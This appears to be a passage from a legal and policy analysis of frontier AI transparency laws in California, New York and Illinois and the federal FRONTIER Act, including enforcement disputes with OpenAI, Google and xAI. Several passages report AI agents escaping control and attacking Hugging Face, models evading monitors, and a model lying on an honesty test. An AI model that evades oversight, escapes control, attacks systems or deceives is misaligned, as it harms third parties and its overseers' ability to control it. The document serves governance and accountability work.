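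But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side.

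The good-faith exception would not help OpenAI much here, because it covers statements, not failures to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 doesn't explain how. The published words should probably count for more than the company's intentions, since a company could otherwise escape almost any promise by saying it had meant something narrower.

Proving that OpenAI misled the public would be harder. Gallagher notes that OpenAI describes itself in the system card's introduction as "activating associated safeguards", but concedes on a later page that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction could get the wrong impression, but the full card disclosed the problem.

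OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes and justifies the change. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires developers to choose a safety plan, follow it, and be honest about it.

The group also questioned Google's February 12 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework at the time called for evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations, and later added that Google had done further safety tests.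 A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible, but only Google's records could confirm it. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days before its report appeared, which would raise the question of whether Google met its duty to publish on time.

Precise promises are easier to check. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but anyone could see the conflict by comparing the two numbers.

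### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers four categories of risk. It defines three tiers of capability for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. The table gives the upper two tiers in shortened form.

| Category | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
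| Cyber offense | Removes obstacles that keep small groups from scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on protected targets |
| CBRN | Helps someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself with tools and equipment |
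| Loss of control | Matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, published on September 14, Forlini (2026) reported a new analysis by the Midas Project. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by giving no risk tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

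OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, which had recently drawn public attention because of OpenAI's own agents.

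The wording of OpenAI's new framework is looser than Forlini's description of it as a promise to assign every model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself. It doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for any model. The framework defines no tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one in that category.

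Other passages support the Midas Project. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also promises to document its assessment results in a Model Report, which it equates with California's transparency report.

If OpenAI did assign tiers, the required summary of results should arguably include them, since a tier seems to be the main result. OpenAI could answer that a summary need not include every result or use the framework's labels. That answer is fairly convincing for cybersecurity, because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and readers can infer that this roughly corresponds to Tier 3.

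If OpenAI did not assign tiers, it had none to summarize, but it may have failed to follow its new framework. It would then have to explain why using the tiers was not "appropriate and practicable". It could also argue that its Preparedness Framework evaluations implemented the new framework, which describes the two documents as working together.

The Midas Project's case is strongest on loss of control. Besides the findings on evading monitors described earlier, OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. These results may be enough for a "summary" of tests. But Tier 2 depends partly on whether a model can "reliably evade detection", and readers can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra can. OpenAI could have made this clear in one sentence by giving the tier or explaining why it had not assigned one.

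The framework also leaves unclear whether the system card is the transparency report. It says that OpenAI "also" publishes details in system cards, which suggests that the two are separate documents. A Model Report sent only to the European regulator would not satisfy California's requirement. If the system card is the California report, it has to include the required summaries.

SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each deficient report as one violation, three reports could bring a maximum penalty of $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, three models each missing tiers in three categories would make nine violations, with a maximum of $9 million. To obtain either total, the Attorney General would have to sue, win, and persuade the court that each violation deserves the highest penalty.

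### When a company has two frameworks

OpenAI now has a detailed policy that it treats as its main guide and a separate document for regulators, which may make its promises harder to enforce. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't specify which ones apply to each tier. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had arisen after May, OpenAI could have argued that the misalignment safeguards belonged to a voluntary policy that SB 53 doesn't cover.

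Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate, because a company that could be penalized for breaking any ambitious promise may stop making such promises, but readers then need to know which promises are legally enforceable.

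Many companies' safety frameworks, even detailed ones, omitted important elements or described them vaguely, which makes it hard to prove that a company broke its own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, and the criteria were stricter than SB 53.

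### What the Attorney General has done

When Nolan asked about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action followed on that complaint or the one about risk tiers, though the office could be investigating either privately.

In response to the break-in at Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. On November 16, his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI.

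Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes the allegations. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. In an August report on the break-in, OpenAI had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

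The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. These accusations resemble violations of SB 53's duties to follow a framework and make no false statements. The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. But a case under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on a violation of another statute, so this one could still rely on SB 53.

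Under the older laws, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay restitution and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Section 22757.15 provides only for a civil penalty, but SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies under other laws in place. The older laws also let the state challenge OpenAI's conduct during testing without showing that the company broke a specific promise in its framework or that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

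The Unfair Competition Law's penalties look smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the total could reach 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each misleading communication with consumers as a violation, as California courts have sometimes done, because OpenAI has a very large audience.

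The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on that claim. If the Attorney General has trouble getting internal records with a subpoena, a watchdog group working from published cards has little chance of proving what happened inside a company.

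Gallagher argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, which she reports was valued at $730 billion. That penalty, the maximum for one violation, is about $1.40 for every $1 million of the company's value. A public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk could harm it far more through lost customers and political trust, but only if someone brings a case.

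### The free-speech objection

A company could also challenge the reporting duties themselves under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts usually accept rules that make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells, such as a food's ingredients, if the rules are reasonable and not too burdensome. But courts normally apply "strict scrutiny" when the government makes a company express a view on a controversial subject. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law restricts speech no more than necessary.

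Elon Musk's X Corp. won such a case against California. A 2022 state law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they moderated them. California argued that the reports were factual and helped consumers understand the services they used. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in September 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the reports made companies take positions on politically contested questions, in categories the state had chosen, and were neither advertising nor just a description of the terms of a sale. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the disputed sections, but the duty to publish terms of service remained.

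Musk's xAI had less success against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, the company argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. California replied that the law required only general, factual information about a commercial product. In March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, but did not make a final decision on whether it is constitutional. He found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough, and that the law did not require the company to give its opinions. He also rejected the idea that no consumer could use information about training data to judge a model.

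The reasoning in the xAI ruling applies most easily to the seven basic facts in a transparency report. A release date or a list of supported languages is uncontroversial information about a product. The same is mostly true of the summary of outside evaluators' involvement. xAI's argument about trade secrets would be weaker against SB 53, which explicitly lets companies redact them.

The summaries of risk assessments are more open to legal challenge. A company has to interpret its tests and judge a danger that experts dispute before it can report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. To challenge the requirement, it could cite *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, another Ninth Circuit decision from 2024. In *NetChoice*, the court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content.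 Both decisions bind federal trial judges in California, unlike Bernal's ruling.

California would have good answers to a First Amendment challenge. AB 587 and the children's law concerned which speech companies should allow or treat as harmful, while SB 53 concerns deaths, injuries and property damage. The state defines catastrophic risk, but each company chooses its own tests and thresholds and reports its own conclusions. Transparency reports also accompany a product's release, so they look more like safety labels than AB 587's twice-yearly reports to the state. The summaries therefore have a better chance of surviving than the requirements in *X Corp.* had, though the outcome is uncertain. The July 2025 draft would have been more vulnerable because it required companies to explain why they had decided to release a model.

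The false-statement rule could restrict political speech, because it covers any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a company's models. The state could probably punish a false safety claim in a system card, since the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading claims that a company makes to sell a product. But if a chief executive wrote a newspaper essay arguing that regulation was unnecessary because the company's models were harmless, a court might treat the essay as political speech and give it much stronger protection.

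Even a successful challenge might remove only part of SB 53, because if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force where they can work without it. A company that overturned the requirement to publish the four summaries would probably still have to publish the seven basic facts, but it would no longer have to disclose whether it had tested the model for catastrophic risk.

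## New York, Illinois and the bills in Congress, 2026

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will also require transparency reports, with lists of required contents that match California's almost word for word. The laws differ mostly in how each state checks the reports and punishes violations. New York has given a state office the power to write rules, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, goes further than either state, but it would also stop states from imposing many rules of their own.

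### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The text she signed, S. 6953-B, did not require a transparency report. Companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol before releasing a model. They would also have had to keep, but not publish, test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The text would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

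The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed this text in March 2026 and replaced the whole article with one based on California's law. The bill also moved the start date from 90 days after signing to January 1, 2027.

New York's section on transparency reports, now *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, lists the same seven facts and four summaries as California's, in the same order. As in California, the revenue threshold for large developers is $500 million, companies may use a system card, and the same rules apply to redactions and false statements. New York left out California's non-binding encouragement to follow industry best practices.

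The rewrite lets readers learn something about how a particular model did on its tests, whereas the December text would have shown them only a company's general safety plan. But the state lost more than readers gained, because it can no longer punish a company for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model as long as the company publishes what it must, tells the truth and follows its own framework.

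### What New York adds to California's law

California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" subjects such as danger thresholds and safeguards, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. New York's wording could lead to fuller transparency reports, since the four summaries depend on the framework. A framework with only a commitment to "appropriate testing for severe risks" might satisfy California, but it would be hard to call detailed. Most companies will probably publish one framework for both states, so Californians may benefit from New York's wording too.

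Nobody has defined "in detail" yet, but New York's law creates an office that can do so by adopting rules. The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make companies disclose how long outside evaluators had access to a model, a requirement that California's legislators deleted from SB 53. A company might object that the law only lets the office "consider" such requirements. That seems a strained reading of a section about rulemaking, but a court may have to decide.

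Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office. Unlike a transparency report, the statement describes the company and contains nothing about its models. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires it to list the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. For a private company, that means anyone who owns at least 5 percent now or did in the past five years. A company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its details change materially, and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and it could owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

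The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list is useful because outsiders often can't tell whether a private company has passed $500 million in revenue, and therefore whether its report should include the four summaries.

New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company published three deficient reports and a court treated each as one violation, the maximum would be $7 million, compared with $3 million in California. As in California, these penalties do not apply to smaller developers such as Saltmarsh.

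New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one happened, instead of California's 15 days. But New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might still not qualify. New York also left out California's protections for employees who report violations, which makes it harder for the state to learn that a company has broken its framework.

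Two bills would have addressed that problem. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) in May, and New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), with the same text, followed on July 29. Each would require large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they had:

- followed their frameworks;
- redacted only what the law allows;
- made public statements about catastrophic risk that conflicted with the verifier's findings.

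The verifier would also point out where a framework was too vague to check. It would itself publish a summary of its findings within 60 days, so the company could not delay or soften it. From 2029, companies could use only state-accredited verifiers.

Both bills went to committee, and neither appears to have advanced since. The Assembly bill arrived after the regular session ended, so its sponsors may have intended it mainly as a starting point for 2027. Bills that have not passed by the end of 2026 lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

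### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

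The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's eleven items and also requires large developers to provide their summaries in machine-readable form. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill, reported this requirement. Section 10(c)(3) of the signed law confirms it and gives its purpose as "to facilitate verification of model claims". The requirement covers only the four summaries, so a company can still give the seven facts in ordinary text, and Saltmarsh would not have to change anything.

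The Illinois law does not define "machine-readable". A searchable PDF might qualify, in which case most system cards already comply. A small data file would be much more useful. For Heron's biology test, it could have labeled fields giving the model's score as 58 percent, the experts' average as 46 and the threshold as 40. A program could then collect every company's results in seconds if the companies used the same labels, which the law doesn't require.

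A company that uses a system card must still meet this requirement, because the clause allowing system cards refers to the paragraphs on the seven facts and the four summaries but not to the one on format.

The duty to publish reports has no start date of its own, so it begins with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027. The duty to have a framework and the audits begin a year later. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the same two stages. This timing is slightly awkward because the summaries concern assessments that a company made "pursuant to" its framework. During 2027, a company might argue that it has no framework under Illinois law and therefore nothing to summarize. It would gain little, because California already requires the framework and the summaries.

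Illinois also exempts access given mainly for research, while California exempts only access for developing or evaluating a model. Under Illinois law, Pinecrest could therefore let university scientists study Heron before launch without first publishing a report, even if the scientists were not testing the model for Pinecrest.

### What an auditor could find out

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section includes the rules on transparency reports, redactions, false statements and the confidential summaries of internal use. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit more narrowly, as a check of compliance with the law's framework requirements.

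Suppose Pinecrest releases a successor to Heron in 2028 and publishes a similar report. The auditor could compare the published biology score with the laboratory's records and check that Pinecrest had set the threshold before it ran the test. It could read the redacted passages and judge whether they needed to be secret. It could also look for evidence that the safety committee had met before the release.

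The audit would not show whether the threshold was sensible or the model was safe enough to release, and a company that promised very little could pass easily. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification, which is fair if "verification" means checking that a company kept its promises.

The auditor must have, or be able to hire, people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, although it can forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive papers on its premises. Strict limits like these could make a long technical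 audit difficult.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the full report. The report must describe any material failures to comply, the reasons for them, the auditor's methods, and the information the auditor reviewed. California's July 2025 draft would have kept even the summary from the public.

A yearly audit will often be out of date when it appears. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, so by the time an auditor found a mistake in its report, most users would probably have stopped using the model. Even so, a company that expects an auditor to check its next report against its records has a good reason to get the numbers right.

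The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the Senate adopted in May, set the same maximum penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also made failing to have an audit a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the signed law, also describes a separate penalty for repeat violations. If Pinecrest's first violation anywhere were failing to publish a report on Heron, it could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states.

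### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

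Critics attacked both parts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

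Obernolte then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

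The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies developers differently from the states. It adds up the revenue and AI development spending of each company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
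| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly compliance audit, a filed disclosure statement and confidential reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

This would fix much of the odd result for Saltmarsh. With $90 million in sales, it passes the revenue test, so it would join the large tier once it had spent $1 billion of its $3 billion on AI. Under the state laws, it can spend all $3 billion and remain in the lower tier. A company with almost no revenue would still stay out of the large tier, however much it spent.

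Pinecrest would certainly count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion. To count as very large, it would need at least $10 billion in spending and more than $1 billion in sales from the other two years on top of its $4 billion. The bill applies the tests on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could move into a higher category within weeks instead of waiting for January.

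### What a federal report would contain

Section 4(d) of the FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, also lists eleven items. Unlike California's list, it omits the developer's website and includes a description of any substantial modification to the model. The other six facts and the four summary topics are close to California's.

The federal bill would require every frontier developer, small or large, to cover all eleven items. A small company without a framework would have no framework assessments to describe, but it would still have to disclose the extent to which it used outsiders to assess the model. California requires that disclosure only of large developers.

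The bill is also unclear about how much companies must write. California requires "summaries" of assessments and results, while the bill requires "information relating to" them, which sounds no stricter. A later paragraph requires "the summaries described in this subsection" to be machine-readable, although the subsection doesn't describe any summaries. The sentence closely matches one in Illinois's law, so the drafters may have copied it without adjusting the rest. The machine-readable requirement probably covers the four items on risk, but it could cover the whole report.

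Such gaps matter less than they would in California, because the Under Secretary for AI Security could set the format and procedures by regulation. Requiring the same labeled fields from every company, for example, would make the reports much easier to compare. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. If these were specific enough, companies could no longer justify thin reports by pointing to undemanding frameworks.

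The rules on secrecy differ from the states' in several ways:

- **Grounds for redaction.** A company could redact material to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", as well as for California's reasons. Pinecrest might use this to hide how often Heron's biology filter fails.
- **Need for redaction.** California allows only redactions that are "necessary". The bill doesn't use that word for transparency reports, which seems to give companies more freedom.
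- **Unredacted copies.** The company would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. In California it only has to keep the redacted information for five years.
- **Confidential releases.** If a company released a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security, it could postpone the public report by giving it to the Under Secretary instead.

The last rule could cover a model that Pinecrest supplied to an intelligence agency. It would not cover the 30 companies that built Heron into their products before launch if the secrecy was meant to surprise competitors.

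The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than those in the state laws. It forbids a company to knowingly mislead readers in a transparency report about the subjects the report must cover, but does not apply to false claims in speeches, blog posts or interviews. This limit would greatly reduce the risk of punishing political speech and would leave other dishonest safety claims to consumer protection law.

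The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Losing control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt, so companies would probably have to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours.

### Compliance audits and licensed verifiers

Large developers would need a yearly audit from the law's first anniversary. Most of the terms match Illinois's, including the rules on independence and the duty to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But under the federal bill, the auditor would check only compliance with the framework, so the audit would not have to cover the seven facts or the redactions.

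Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, so it should not pass a weak framework that the company had followed perfectly, though an auditor could.

The process would run roughly as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends the company and the Under Secretary a report on any weaknesses and how to correct them.
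2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary its response, including that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO later decided that its approval no longer held, for example because a model had developed a new ability, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

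Sending the report to the government and the company at the same time makes it hard for the company to negotiate changes before the government sees it. Officials who thought a published version hid too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. The state laws and the European Code give outsiders no comparable way to learn what an independent expert thinks of a company's safeguards.

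The standard that IVOs would apply is much less precise. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Both are very hard to estimate, and the standard seems to permit a large risk if the expected benefits are even larger. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the same model, and the company would have a reason to choose the more optimistic one. The Under Secretary could revoke the license of an IVO that approved inadequate safeguards, but people harmed by a model could sue the IVO only for willful misconduct.

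### A fine for every day

The FRONTIER Act's basic penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day that a violation continues would count as a separate violation. xAI published the model card for Grok 4 about 42 days after the launch. A delay that long could cost a company up to $42 million under the federal bill, but no more than $1 million in California if a court treated the late report as one violation.

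The penalty would also apply to small frontier developers. A fine that Pinecrest could pay from a few days' revenue might bankrupt Saltmarsh, although the bill sets only a maximum. State attorneys general who opted into the system could sue too, but a federal case about the same violation would pause theirs.

Beyond fines, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An urgent order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days, and the company could not normally challenge it in court until the Secretary had issued a final order. New York gave up a much weaker version of this power when it repealed the December 2025 text.

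### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's proposals

In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

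Few organizations have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and a slow licensing process could keep some of them out, a problem Anthropic's version would have avoided. But without licensing, the government has less control over evaluators who are too close to the companies that pay them. Anthropic's version would also have required the government to go to court before acting, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government acts first and the company then objects. Going to court first would protect companies better against a mistaken or political decision, but a court might take too long in an emergency.

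Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding plan in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

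Amodei's plan also covers the period before release, when no transparency report is due. Evaluators inside a company could see how it used a new model for its own research. But the public would learn their findings only if the law also required someone to publish them, as the FRONTIER Act does for its auditors and IVOs.

### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the June draft's freeze on state laws, but it has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

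- disclosures about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage it;
- reports of safety incidents.

These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The federal law might not preempt all of them, because "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that its reporting duties are not new because they predate the federal law. A developer would answer that "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements, and that a ban on *enforcing* state laws would do little if it did not cover existing ones. The developer probably has the better argument, but Congress could prevent years of litigation by naming the laws it wants to replace.

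It is also unclear whether states could still require reports on models below the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The section on state laws refers to any "AI model", but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models only. This could matter more over time, because the Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

States would still be able to enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules that protect children, and rules on what their own agencies buy. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue to the extent that it relies on older consumer protection and nuisance laws. The state's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies may also remain in force, since they are not on the list of forbidden subjects.

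Timing is a more serious problem. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with capacity for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed any, these developers would never have to hire one, and states could not require independent verification instead.

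### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte argues that the act would give developers "clear rules of the road". Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on such laws, also describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork.

The differences between state laws do not yet make transparency reports much harder to produce. Pinecrest could satisfy all three states with one system card and one data file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since companies release the same models throughout the country. The extra work comes mainly from separate disclosure statements, different deadlines for reporting incidents and the Illinois audit.

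However, the burden on companies could grow, because New York's office can write new rules and California's legislators are considering a lower casualty threshold. If New York also passed its verification bill, a company might have to pay two outside bodies to check the same framework in different ways. Experts who can do these checks are scarce, and repeating each other's work would waste their time. A federal office would also be better placed to judge secret information about weapons or foreign hackers.

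The first argument for keeping the state laws is that they are already in place. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", Capitol News Illinois reported. The second argument is that states can try ideas that others then adopt. Illinois built on California's law within a year, and parts of the FRONTIER Act are so similar to the Illinois text that one probably influenced the other.

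States also provide a backup if federal officials lose interest. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on one Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. An administration that disliked the law could write vague minimum standards, license few verifiers and rarely ask for penalties. State attorneys general could still sue, but only to enforce whatever the federal rules required.

As written, the federal bill would give readers more information than any state law does, especially through the published assessments. Replacing the state laws with it would be worthwhile if the federal system worked, but not if Congress removed the state rules first and the federal ones came late or never. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

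Illinois law already lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, provided that the federal rules are substantially equivalent and include independent audits. Illinois could withdraw the designation if those rules became too weak. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for incident reports. If all three states accepted equivalent federal rules in this way, companies would get most of the benefits of a single rulebook, and the states would keep some influence over its quality.

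As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The table compares the state laws with the bills that legislators have formally introduced.

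| Text | What the report contains | Who can read it | Outside verification | Highest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Seven facts; four summaries from large developers | The public | None | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | No report on each model; a safety protocol instead | The public, with redactions | None | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
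| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | The public | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| New York, S. 10373 and A. 11636 | No change | The public, which would also get the verifier's summary | Yearly; accredited verifiers from 2029 | Same as the amended RAISE Act | Not passed |
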